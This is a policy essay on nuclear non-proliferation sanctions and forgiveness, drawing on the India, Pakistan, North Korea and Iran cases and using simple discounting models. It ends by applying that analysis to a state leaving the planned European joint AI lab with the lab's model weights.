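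But North Korea's prospects are probably worse than India's were. India needed the consent of exporters, several of which wanted its business, while North Korea also needs the Security Council to lift sanctions, a step any permanent member can veto. India also accepted trading rights without formal recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, whereas Kim has held out for American acceptance of his nuclear programme, which may prolong his isolation.

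Some governments seem to be softening. *State visit must not legitimize North Korea's nuclear status*, a Korea JoongAng Daily editorial from December 2026, complains that Chinese official documents mention denuclearisation less and less. It also criticises Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, for describing Kim as less expansionist than Iran, and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, for suggesting that the North's arsenal is a defensive measure of last resort. But these are changes in language, and a senior South Korean official told The Korea Times that the United States still rejects talks premised on North Korea possessing nuclear weapons.

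Time alone probably does very little to bring about accommodation. Between 1974 and 2005 the Soviet Union collapsed, India's economy grew, and American strategists began looking for a partner against China. The longer a state survives its penalties, the more chances it has to benefit from changes like these, but they aren't guaranteed.

### Too few cases to separate the explanations

North Korea broke the NPT, and it is also poor, hostile to Washington and an exporter of weapons technology. India has a large market, good relations with Washington and a better export record, and it never joined the treaty. Comparing the two therefore can't show which of these differences explains why they were treated differently.

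Pakistan's case narrows the possible explanations a little. Pakistan broke no treaty and was very useful to the United States, but it has no waiver, so those two conditions cannot be sufficient. It also had both a small market and the Khan network, and there is no way to tell which counted more against it. No state provides the ideal comparison, which would be a rich friend of Washington that had joined the NPT, broken it and kept its bombs.

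The cases also influenced one another. China helped Pakistan's weapons programme, and American intelligence officials claimed that Pakistan was a key supplier of enrichment technology to North Korea (Squassoni 2006, *Weapons of Mass Destruction*). One presidential order waived nuclear-related sanctions on both India and Pakistan (Federal Register 2001, *Waiver of Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India and Pakistan*). Because the four cases are connected, they provide less information than four independent ones would.

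The three cases can still disprove simple rules. China shows that a bad export record does not always prevent accommodation, and Pakistan shows that staying outside the NPT does not always lead to a waiver. Of the five explanations, strategic usefulness has the best support, because American policy towards Pakistan changed with events in Afghanistan while the other factors stayed much the same. But that evidence mainly concerns penalties that one government controls. Market size and export record are more plausible explanations for the NSG's decision, which needed many governments' consent.

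### What a government could infer about itself

A government with a new arsenal could reasonably hope for relief from American sanctions within a few years if Washington needed its help. It should expect to lose that relief once the need passed, as Pakistan did in 1990. UN sanctions would be harder to escape, because a friendly great power could weaken their enforcement but could not repeal them.

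The government should expect to wait decades for open nuclear trade, and would probably also need a market that several large exporters wanted. A single patron might sell to it sooner, on the patron's terms. Recognition under the NPT is practically impossible, and India's experience suggests that trade does not fully make up for the lack of it. ISDP's *After the India-US Civil Nuclear Agreement* (2022) argues that India's nuclear status remains far from normal despite American acceptance.

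A government leaving the joint lab could improve its chances of being accommodated by not sharing its technology with other countries and by becoming a better customer, but it could not plan on becoming strategically useful. When the United States cut off aid in April 1979, Pakistan could not have known that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan eight months later would lead to the return of American aid. A leader would also have to consider who would eventually benefit. Indira Gandhi, who was prime minister when India first tested, died 24 years before India received its waiver.

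## Does accommodating one state encourage others to follow?

Suppliers reopened nuclear trade with India in 2008, 34 years after it tested a nuclear device. India's leaders could not have known in 1974 that this would happen, but leaders who have considered building weapons since 2008 know that it did. If this has made them more willing to build weapons, India's exemption weakened the threat meant to stop them. In theory, the size of that effect depends largely on how much a government cares about penalties decades away.

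### How much late forgiveness reduces a punishment

Suppose that punishment costs a state c each year and lasts T years, and that its government counts next year's cost as d times this year's, where d is between 0 and 1. The costs add up to c + cd + cd² and so on for T years, so the total weight of the punishment in the government's decision is

c(1 − d^T) / (1 − d)

If the punishment never ends, its weight is c / (1 − d).

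In an invented example, c is 3, in any unit. An impatient government, with d = 0.9, gives a loss ten years away about a third of the weight it gives the same loss today. A patient government, with d = 0.97, gives it about three-quarters.

| Length of punishment | Weight if d = 0.9 | Share of permanent weight | Weight if d = 0.97 | Share of permanent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 30.0 | 100% | 100.0 | 100% |
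| 34 years (India's wait for nuclear trade) | 29.2 | 97% | 64.5 | 64% |
| 10 years | 19.5 | 65% | 26.3 | 26% |
| 5 years | 12.3 | 41% | 14.1 | 14% |
| 3 years (about as long as the sanctions on Pakistan's 1998 tests) | 8.1 | 27% | 8.7 | 9% |

Forgiveness after 34 years reduces the punishment by less than 3 percent for the impatient government and by more than a third for the patient one.

The same arithmetic shows which governments a precedent could tempt. If weapons are worth b a year to a government indefinitely, it will want them whenever b exceeds c(1 − d^T). If punishment is permanent, that threshold is 3, however patient the government is. If the government expects forgiveness after 34 years, the threshold falls to 2.92 for the impatient government and 1.93 for the patient one. India's precedent would therefore sway an impatient government only if it already valued weapons almost enough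 to build them, but it could sway a larger number of patient governments because their threshold falls much further.

No government knows T in advance. Suppose the punishment has a one in 34 chance of ending each year, and so lasts 34 years on average. Its weight falls to 23.7 for the impatient government and 51.3 for the patient one, because it might end early and the early years count most. Examples of quick relief should therefore encourage other governments more than examples of late relief. On this reasoning, the lifting of American sanctions on Pakistan in 2001 was a more dangerous precedent than India's exemption.

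Nobody can measure d for a real government. A leader who expects to lose office soon may be less patient than the officials who run a weapons programme for decades. The formula also uses the same cost for every year, but the sanctions on North Korea became severe only after about ten years. A government looking ahead would have given those later costs less weight.

### Why governments stop punishing

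A threat can be worth making but not worth carrying out once the act is done, a problem called time inconsistency. Before India's 1974 nuclear test, its suppliers had good reason to threaten a long embargo. Afterward, an embargo could not undo the test, and it cost the suppliers sales. The main remaining reason to keep it was to deter other countries that might be watching. Every government benefits from that deterrence, but each supplier loses its own sales, so each would rather leave the punishing to others. A government considering nuclear weapons can foresee this and take the threat less seriously from the start.

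In *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal*, George Perkovich writes that governments tell themselves they will stand firm next time. But if the next offender also matters to them economically or politically, he writes, someone will say, "Well, we did it for India and for Iran, why not for X?"

One remedy is to decide on the punishment beforehand. The NPT does not mention sanctions, as Paul notes in *Strengthening the non-proliferation regime*. From the 1970s, the US Congress tried this remedy by passing laws that made some penalties compulsory. But when those laws required sanctions on India and Pakistan in 1998, Congress within months began giving the president power to waive them. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, wanted the UN Security Council to adopt a binding resolution in advance, covering any state that left the NPT after breaking its safeguards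 agreement. Perkovich supported the idea because it might stop governments from calculating that suppliers would eventually accommodate them.

### The case for leaving room for forgiveness

Permanent punishment has a drawback too, because it leaves a state with no reason for restraint after its first breach unless other governments hold a further penalty in reserve. If the state will lose 3 units a year forever whatever it does, then a second test, a larger arsenal or the sale of a bomb design adds nothing to its losses.

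Suppose instead that they offer to end the punishment after ten years if the state does not test again. Before its first test, the impatient government in the example would give the punishment a weight of 19.5 instead of 30, so the offer reduces the original deterrent by about a third. But the state would then lose relief worth 10.5 if it tested again. An offer of forgiveness after 34 years barely reduces the deterrent, but the relief is worth only 0.8 at the outset, so the government has hardly any reason not to test again in the early years. The relief becomes more valuable as the date approaches, reaching 17.7 five years beforehand.

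Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, makes a related argument in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). A threat of sanctions deters a government only if it believes that it can avoid them by holding back. In Miller's view the United States has spent three decades undermining that belief:

- Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. The sanctions stayed in place, and the United States overthrew its government in 2003.
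- North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994, but the benefits it was promised, including an easing of sanctions, came late or not at all. It then secretly began enriching uranium.
- Libya gave up its programmes in 2003 in exchange for sanctions relief and informal security assurances. Eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that brought down its leader, Muammar Qaddafi.
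- Iran accepted limits in a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers. President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying.

In the formula, c should be the difference between what a state suffers if it builds weapons and what it suffers if it doesn't. If a state already suffers 2 units a year without building weapons, and is threatened with 3 if it builds them, c is only 1.

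Miller's examples support rewarding states that limit or give up their programmes, but not forgiving a state that keeps its bombs, as the suppliers did with India in return for rather weak conditions. A government that compares Libya with India could conclude that it is safer to keep a weapons programme and wait than to trade it away. If so, both cases encourage proliferation, and the remedy would be to make relief depend more closely on what a state does.

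### What critics of the India deal predicted

Critics of the deal made several predictions that can now be checked. *US Arm Twisting Wins India a Nuclear Waiver* (Bidwai 2008) collected many of them two days after the NSG granted the exemption. *All Eyes on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Squassoni 2008) had warned a few weeks earlier of damage to the group's rules. Srivastava, who thought the deal was a net gain, reported a widespread fear that other nuclear aspirants would seek similar waivers.

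| Prediction | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| India would enlarge its arsenal and set off an arms race in Asia | Bidwai | India has about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170, but the deal's contribution is unclear |
| It would be harder to contain the programmes of Iran and North Korea | Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted by Bidwai | Mostly wrong for a decade: the Security Council adopted nine more sanctions resolutions on North Korea by 2017, and Iran accepted limits in 2015 |
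| The 2010 review conference could hardly agree on measures to strengthen the NPT | Kimball | The conference adopted a final document by consensus |
| The NSG would struggle to restrict exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology | Squassoni | It tightened those rules in 2011 and made NPT membership a criterion |
| Suppliers might keep trading with India after another test | Squassoni | India has not tested since 1998 |
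| Other states would seek waivers | A fear reported by Srivastava | No other state has received one |

Bidwai cited a report by independent experts that found the eight reactors India kept outside safeguards could yield enough plutonium for as many as 40 bombs a year. At that rate, India would now have enough for about 700 more bombs. Its actual stockpile suggests that it has used only a small part of this capacity, unless it is storing a lot of plutonium.

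It is hard to tell how much the deal contributed to Pakistan's build-up. Perkovich writes that Pakistan thought the deal increased the threat from India, and that it therefore needed to produce more material for weapons itself. Pakistan was building a third reactor at Khushab for this purpose, but had planned it before the deal. Perkovich also thought that a resentful Pakistan might refuse to negotiate a ban on producing such material, even though a ban would help it.

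The critics were right that the NSG would become less strict. India's exemption presumably made it awkward for the United States to object when China went ahead with new reactors for Pakistan in 2010, although China did not cite India to defend the sale. This loosening changed who could buy reactors, but it did not prompt Pakistan to build weapons, which it had done long before.

Perkovich also reports that at least one state, which he does not name, put off adopting the Additional Protocol because its leaders were dismayed that India was being rewarded. Hardly anyone had predicted this effect. His source was a single conversation with an official in 2009. If the account is accurate, the deal weakened inspections in at least one state, but postponing an inspection agreement is much less serious than building a bomb.

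### Which governments cited India

North Korea cited the Indian precedent before the NSG had approved it. In July 2008, according to Perkovich, a North Korean diplomat said that a power plant promised in 1994 would have to be running before his country finished disarming. When told that this contradicted the basic rules of non-proliferation, he replied, "You did it for India." He added that the United States could treat a state differently whenever it chose, and had done so for India because it had decided India was a friend.

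North Korea had already tested a bomb by then, so the Indian deal cannot have persuaded it to build one. The diplomat was using India to bargain for a reactor. His explanation of the deal was fairly accurate, and it should have discouraged governments that were not friends of the United States and were unlikely to become so.

Some Iranians similarly told Perkovich in private that they believed, or hoped, other countries would accept Iran's enrichment programme and drop their sanctions because Iran was important in the way India was. This expectation of forgiveness, based on India's example, comes closest to the effect that critics feared. The Iranians were partly right for a time, since the 2015 agreement let Iran keep some enrichment and gave it sanctions relief, though in return for limits much tighter than any India had accepted on its weapons programme. But Iran's nuclear programme was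 under way long before 2005, and the people Perkovich describes were talking about enrichment, which the NPT does not forbid.

Pakistan wanted the same access to nuclear trade that India had obtained. Perkovich thought the Nuclear Suppliers Group should respond by publishing criteria that any state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could satisfy. A demand for equal terms can damage the trade rules, but Pakistan already had the bomb, so its demand is not evidence that accommodating one state encourages others to seek weapons.

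South Korea and Saudi Arabia would be better tests, because neither has nuclear weapons and both have shown some interest in the option. In *The End of Inhibition?*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) attribute recent South Korean talk of acquiring weapons to North Korea's arsenal, which has made American promises of protection less convincing. Their explanation does not involve India's treatment. In April 2023 the United States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear matters, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build weapons.

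The United States wants strict conditions on any nuclear technology it sells to Saudi Arabia, but Saudi Arabia can turn to other suppliers. Anderson and colleagues compare this to American negotiations with Vietnam in 2014. Vietnam gave only a non-binding statement that it would forgo enrichment, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell it reactors with fewer conditions. A Saudi negotiator could also cite India's exemption, but competition among suppliers would give Saudi Arabia the same leverage if India had never received it.

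There is even less reason to think that the deal changed Brazil's intentions. Brazil had joined the NPT in the 1990s, and as a member of the NSG it could have blocked the exemption. Perkovich does not list Brazil among the countries that drew lessons from India.

There is no documented case of a government deciding to build weapons because suppliers accommodated India. But a government that reasoned this way would have a strong motive to hide it, so public statements can't settle the question.

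### What the sanctions studies measured

Statistical studies avoid that problem by looking at what states do. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a data set he compiled of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes. He found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting.

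Both results have the same explanation. Governments that depend heavily on the United States for trade and security have a lot to lose, so they don't start nuclear weapons programs. Those that start anyway have little to lose or are very determined, so sanctions rarely change their minds. Matthew Fuhrmann compares this to traffic laws in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book. To judge whether speeding fines work, you have to look at the drivers who keep to the limit as well as those who get tickets.

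The numbers fit this account. Fuhrmann, citing Miller's book, reports that sanctions stopped an existing programme in only 3 of 22 cases. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* says that nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980. Only Iran and Iraq have done so since, and neither depended much on the United States.

Imposed sanctions have worked mainly when they came as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before Congress passed its laws, so they had not expected such a heavy penalty and backed down when they faced it. Miller likewise concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that a credible threat can stop an ongoing programme if the state is dependent and had underestimated the risk.

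If Miller is right, accommodation could do harm without anyone noticing at first. The threat of punishment deters dependent governments because they expect it to be carried out. Quickly accommodating one state after another would weaken that expectation long before any new weapons programmes were discovered. His data end in 2000, eight years before India's exemption, so they cannot show whether this has happened.

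It is also unclear how much of the decline in new programmes was due to sanctions. Julia Macdonald points out in the same set of reviews that the exporting countries began restricting supplies in the mid-1970s, about when American sanctions became credible. Fuhrmann wonders whether Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 also reflects the NPT's influence, although Miller found a similar pattern whether or not he accounted for treaty membership.

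A rough calculation extends the evidence to 2026. If two programmes started between 1980 and 2008, and new ones kept starting at the same average rate, the chance of seeing none in the 18 years since would be about 28 percent. If the exemption had doubled the rate, the chance would be about 8 percent. There is no public evidence of a new programme since 2008, which makes a large effect less likely but is compatible with a small one. A secret programme or a different count of the earlier ones could overturn this result.

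### How other governments react to a new nuclear state

An earlier success can also make it harder for the next state to follow. Miller argues in his book that China's test in 1964 and India's in 1974 made American officials fear a chain reaction, in which each new nuclear state would lead others to build weapons, and tighten their policy in response. Andrew Coe, another reviewer in Saunders and colleagues, doubts that the chain reaction was ever very strong. Even after six other countries had nuclear weapons, the United States could still stop most of the rest from getting them.

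Coe suggests that the tests exposed gaps in the rules. China had shown that a country with modest industry could build a bomb, and India had shown that such a country could do so with imports meant for peaceful use. The NPT and the NSG then closed much of each gap. A government that wanted to copy India's route in 1980 would have found it harder to buy a reactor like CIRUS without inspections, even if it expected to be forgiven eventually. The 2008 exemption, by contrast, loosened the rules, and only for India.

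Coe and Miller also disagree about rewards, which Miller considers less effective than sanctions in getting states to abandon weapons programmes. Coe replies that the two should work in the same way, since both make stopping more attractive relative to continuing. He thinks American rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both countries expected to receive them whether or not they stopped. His argument has not been tested properly, but it is a good one, and it also applies to accommodation, since a state has no reason to behave better if it expects relief regardless.

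Reopening trade can at least give suppliers something to withdraw later. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek weapons, partly because such programmes attract monitoring and make a state more vulnerable to sanctions. On this view, India has more to lose from a new test now than it had before 2008. But Perkovich worries that stockpiled fuel and suppliers' contracts would protect India if it tested again, and only another test would show which view is right.

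Anderson and colleagues think that American non-proliferation policy is losing its force because of the relative decline of American power, partisan conflict in Washington and a loss of legitimacy abroad. They do not list India's exemption as a cause. The United States supplied only 4 of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun between 2000 and their 2023 article, while China and Russia supplied 19. States that depend less on America have less to fear from its sanctions, so the annual cost c may have fallen regardless of any change in T. Anderson and colleagues do not expect a wave of new nuclear states, because states rarely build weapons and whether they do depends on much besides American policy.

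### Iran's threat to leave the treaty

Iran is the most important recent case. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow in June 2025, and by March 2026 they were at war with Iran again. On 28 March the Iranian member of parliament Malek Shariati announced a fast-tracked bill to withdraw from the NPT, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). The bill would also repeal the law on Iran's commitments under the 2015 agreement and support a new pact with friendly countries on peaceful nuclear technology.

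In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations, with 23 of its 35 members in favour and Russia, China and Niger against. Iranian lawmakers then submitted a bill to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), as Press TV reported on 20 September in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, reported in *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* that the speaker still had to approve the bill for debate. It also quoted Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, as saying that Iran remained committed to not building weapons but might leave the treaty in response to threats.

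The argument continued in November. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate, even though the American midterm elections seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for the time being. Two days later, Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported that a senior lawmaker had made similar demands for withdrawal.

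The lawmakers say they want to leave because the treaty did not protect Iran. Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for parliament's national security committee, said it had brought Iran "no benefit" and had not prevented repeated attacks on its facilities. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, which quotes him, does not report him or his colleagues mentioning India. These public statements, mostly in state or partisan media, show how supporters justify leaving but may not show what Iran's leaders privately expect.

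There are several other plausible reasons. After Trump left the 2015 agreement, 72 percent of Iranians in a survey cited by Anderson and colleagues agreed that the experience showed concessions were not worthwhile. The bills may also be a bargaining tactic, since the first was supposed to be urgent and Iran was still in the treaty more than seven months later. Iran's government may also have noticed that Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, has been bombed twice, while North Korea, which has them, has not been bombed. That would be a stronger argument for building a bomb than India's trade rights.

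The proposed pact with friendly countries suggests some hope of accommodation. Shariati mentioned members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, both of which include China and Russia. His plan resembles Pakistan's reliance on Chinese reactors more than India's exemption, which every supplier had to agree to.

Iran also illustrates Miller's point about assurances. It was under sanctions and attack while still a member, so leaving would add less to its punishment than it would for a member in good standing. Other governments could discourage withdrawal by threatening more punishment or by assuring Iran that it would be better off staying. That assurance would be hard to make convincingly after 2018.

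### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's members last agreed on a final document at their 2010 review conference, less than two years after India's exemption, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). They failed to agree on one at the next three conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026. If the exemption had badly damaged support for the treaty, the damage should have shown most clearly in 2010.

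Accounts differ on why the latest NPT Review Conference failed. Jiji Press blamed disagreement over disarmament. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran, and notes that the previous two conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue. Both accounts may be partly right. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

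Negotiators softened the drafts in search of agreement. An early version included a statement that Iran had not complied with its obligations. The last one included only a statement that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons, which was still in brackets because members disagreed about it. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the negotiators also removed an expression of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme and every mention of denuclearising the Korean peninsula. The conference never adopted the text, so the omission has no formal effect. But some governments evidently no longer wanted to repeat the demand that North Korea disarm, or did not think it worth losing an agreement over.

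## Would punishment and forgiveness work the same way for a joint AI lab?

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) to create a joint research lab. *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, says that the European Commission is taking part and that EFAI pools public computing capacity with private investment. The lab is due to start work only in the second quarter of 2027, so no state could leave with anything yet, but the plans already give some idea of what a departing government would lose and what it could keep.

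### What the seven states have planned

The states are preparing a public consortium to pool their computing capacity, using a legal form that the EU created for shared digital infrastructure. According to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, the consortium will be the shareholder of the lab, a non-profit European company that will hire researchers, choose projects and divide computing time among them. Other states will be able to join.

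Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. They include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. The pledge combines money, computing time and engineering help, but the announcement doesn't give the cash share. The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train most AI models. That equals about 11,400 processors running day and night.

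The governments would provide those hours by reserving time on public computers instead of building a new data centre, so a state that left would keep its own machines by ending the reservation. How much this would hurt the others depends on which countries host the computers, and the launch document doesn't list the hosts.

It is less clear whether a leaver would have any models worth taking. The Polish newspaper Super Express reports that the lab is to follow the principles of open science. If the lab publishes its models' parameters, or weights, outsiders will be able to download them too, and the other members will have no reason to punish a leaver for keeping them. But the founders also hope that companies will grow out of the research, and Libnanews reports that they have not settled the licences for results, models or parameters. If the licences are restrictive, a leaver could take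 something that outsiders lack.

Accounts of the lab's ambitions differ a little. Libnanews describes work on models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says the lab would focus on frontier models (the most capable ones) and reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reported plans for a "European Frontier AI initiative", probably an earlier name for the same project. The initiative's priorities included agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision.

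A lab that tried to match the leading AI companies would have more reason to be secretive, because publishing its best weights would give them to every competitor and to anyone who wanted to misuse them. Its members would probably keep the weights to themselves, and a member that left could then use the shared weights in ways the others had forbidden. The threat of punishment matters most for a closed lab like this, which EFAI may never become.

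### What a leaver could keep

A member of a closed lab can already use its models. A government that leaves therefore gains only the freedom to do what the lab's rules forbid, such as putting a model to military use, selling it abroad or training it further in secret. Whether that freedom lasts depends on what the other members can take back, block or make obsolete.

| What the leaver keeps | Can the others recover it? | Can they stop the leaver using it? | Will it become obsolete? |
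|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | No, because they can't rule out hidden copies | Partly, by withholding chips | Yes, if the lab goes on improving its models |
| **Training methods** | No | No | Slowly |
| **Experienced staff** | Only if the staff want to come back | Partly, by offering them better jobs | Slowly, as they lose touch with the lab's newer work |
| **Computers on its soil** | Not without its consent | Partly, by withholding spare parts and technical support | Yes, over several years |

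Weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in under 15 minutes. If a state that left the lab handed back a disk, or let inspectors watch it delete a file, the remaining members still would not know whether it had another copy. When South Africa gave up its six nuclear devices, inspectors could at least compare its stock of uranium with the records of the plant that had enriched it.

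The lab's members would therefore struggle to demand the equivalent of disarmament. The Security Council requires North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons verifiably. North Korea has not complied, but everyone knows roughly what compliance would look like. A government could delete a model's weights as promised but be unable to prove it. The other members would have to choose between readmitting a state that might still have the model and waiting until the model no longer mattered.

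Training methods are what researchers have learned about preparing data, arranging a training run and avoiding failures. They may matter more than the weights, because a state that left the lab could use them to train new models after the old ones became outdated. Similarly, when the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers from China, it could not take back the training they had given.

The staff of a joint lab would come from many countries, and some would refuse to work for a government that had just broken with their colleagues. The remaining members could also try to hire the leaver's researchers with higher pay and better computers. The Soviet Union could not have done this in 1960, because China could order its physicists to work on the bomb. A democracy that left could offer its researchers money and appeal to their patriotism, but it could hardly stop them from emigrating.

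A government can take control of a data centre on its territory and keep using the computers, much as India kept running the CIRUS reactor for 36 years after its 1974 nuclear test even though Canada had cut off nuclear exports. But the chips would become uncompetitive far sooner, so a government that left the lab would soon need replacements from abroad.

### How this differs from keeping a bomb

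A state that left a joint AI lab could spread its capabilities more easily than a state can spread nuclear ones, because model weights are easy to copy. The customers of A. Q. Khan's network still had to build enrichment plants and run them for years. A leaver could send its weights to an ally in an afternoon and keep its own copy. The other members would therefore have to discourage the leaver from sharing the model as well as from using it. If they had already imposed the maximum punishment, it would give the leaver no reason to refrain from sharing.

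Models also lose their value much faster than weapons. North Korea's plutonium came from an old-fashioned reactor, but its bombs are no less destructive for that. Companies and armies, however, mostly want models that are better than their rivals'. In recent years, developers have released open models that trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years. If that continues, a state that left with a stolen model would lose its advantage fairly quickly, even if nobody punished it.

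A copied model loses its advantage over rivals as it ages, but it keeps its abilities. If it could find weaknesses in software when the departing member copied it, it can still find them two years later. By then defenders may have used newer models to find and repair many of the same weaknesses, but countries with poor defences would remain exposed. The other members would therefore still have to worry about the danger from an old model long after it stopped being a commercial competitor.

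A country that left the lab would also need chips. It could run the model for a few hundred officials on modest equipment, but it would need far more to serve a whole economy or train a successor model. India lost access to foreign uranium for its reactors but still had some of its own, which it could use for weapons. Very few countries could make their own advanced AI chips, so a chip embargo could do more damage than the nuclear embargo on India did.

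But an embargo of this kind would leak. Chips are small and valuable, so they are easier to smuggle than the oil that North Korean tankers collect in Russia. A state that left the lab could also rent computers in another country and send its data there, without any goods crossing a border.

EFAI's members could not impose such an embargo alone. The Netherlands has influence over who can build chip factories through ASML, which makes machines for manufacturing chips. It has much less influence over who can buy finished chips, since the main designers are American. Europe's own computing capacity is also limited. Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* reports that an adviser to the European Commission has proposed raising Europe's share of the world total to 15 percent.

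A nuclear test also shows other governments that a state has built a nuclear explosive, and AI has no equivalent event. The Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea until the country's 2006 test, thirteen years after North Korea broke its safeguards agreement. India's test led other countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

A state's departure from a joint lab would be public, but its later use of the lab's weights might not be. The other members might notice that the state's new products behaved much like the lab's model, or hear about it from a disaffected researcher. The former member could reply that it had trained a similar model from published methods. Governments that did not want to punish it could then say the evidence was unclear, which they could not say about a nuclear test that seismographs had recorded.

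### How long exclusion would have to last

An example with invented numbers shows how the ageing of models affects deterrence. Suppose a state that leaves the lab gains 4 units a month for six months, until rivals have models as good as the one it took. It also loses 1 unit a month from the day it leaves for as long as the lab excludes it. It gains 4 × 6 = 24 units in total, so exclusion must last more than 24 months for the losses to exceed the gain.

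The example leaves out the discounting used in the formula for nuclear punishments because it changes little over two years. How long the leaver's advantage lasts matters much more. The table shows how many months of exclusion would exactly cancel the leaver's gain of 4 units a month, so the lab would need to exclude the leaver for longer than the table shows.

| How long the advantage lasts | If exclusion costs 1 unit a month | If exclusion costs 2 units a month |
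|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 48 months | 24 months |
| 24 months | 96 months | 48 months |

American sanctions over Pakistan's 1998 tests lasted about 40 months, which was short compared with the other nuclear cases. In the main example, a leaver excluded for 40 months would end up 16 units worse off. So if models age quickly, a lab could forgive leavers after three or four years and still deter members from leaving. Exclusion that short is much easier to keep up than a nuclear embargo lasting decades, since the same ministers might still be in office when it ends.

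The threat of exclusion is less effective if a state can cheat without leaving. A government that remained a member while secretly copying the weights and using them for forbidden purposes would be excluded only if the others caught it. If it thought it had a one in two chance of being caught, its expected loss from exclusion would be halved, and the lab would have to threaten more than 48 months of exclusion to deter it.

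How much a state would lose by being excluded is also uncertain, because it depends on what the state can get elsewhere. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has said that Europe "may be behind" in building frontier models. If American companies sell better models than the joint lab can build, a leaver may lose little by losing access to the lab's. Losing the shared computing time would matter more, but a state that left EFAI would still be in the EU and could presumably keep using the 19 AI factories through which the EU gives researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers.

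Leaving a joint lab would hurt a state more if foreign suppliers became less reliable. Von der Leyen said at the December summit that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Yeni Şafak reports that she has also warned that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others". She was arguing for European investment, so she had reason to stress the danger. But a government that believed her would be more reluctant to give up its place in a European lab.

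### If AI speeds up AI research

The example assumes that rivals catch up after six months, however the leaver uses that time. This could be wrong if the leaver can use the model to build a better one. Let r be the share of its advantage that the leaver keeps from one month to the next. Its total gain is then

4 + 4r + 4r² + … = 4 / (1 − r)

Since the leaver loses 1 unit for each month of exclusion, this is also the number of months the lab would have to exclude it. If r is 0.8, that is 20 months, a little less than in the main example. It rises to 40 months if r is 0.9 and to 80 if r is 0.95. If r is 1, the advantage never fades and exclusion can't deter the leaver however long it lasts, so the lab would need a penalty of more than 4 units a month.

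Those who expect a lasting lead think AI systems will take over more and more of the work of AI research. AI companies already use their own models to write software and help run experiments. If each model speeds up the development of the next, a country that left the lab with a good model and a few months' freedom could end up far ahead of countries that had neither. It might also gain enough military or economic power to bear later penalties. Exclusion works slowly, and the country might no longer need the lab by the time exclusion seriously harmed it.

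Those who doubt this can point out that the lab would still have the same model. AI would speed up the lab's research too, and the lab would probably have more computers. Suppose a leaver starts with a fifth of the lab's chips and can't buy more, while the lab doubles its stock every year. The leaver has a tenth as many chips as the lab after one year and a twentieth after two. If research depends on large experiments, the lab will pull ahead, and being outside it will become a greater disadvantage every month.

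Much of this disagreement is over whether progress depends more on computers or on ideas. If computers matter most, faster research helps whoever has the most chips, which is usually the lab, but if a capable model can find improvements that need little computing, a small member that left could keep pace. Present experience can't settle this, because people still choose the research questions and check much of the work, and leading developers have been adding computers while improving their methods.

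The two views also partly concern different rivals. A state that left the lab could fall behind it and still gain a long lead over a neighbour that had no advanced model and could not buy one. If that neighbour was the reason for leaving, the state would care little about the lab's progress. India's arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals, but India built it with China and Pakistan in mind.

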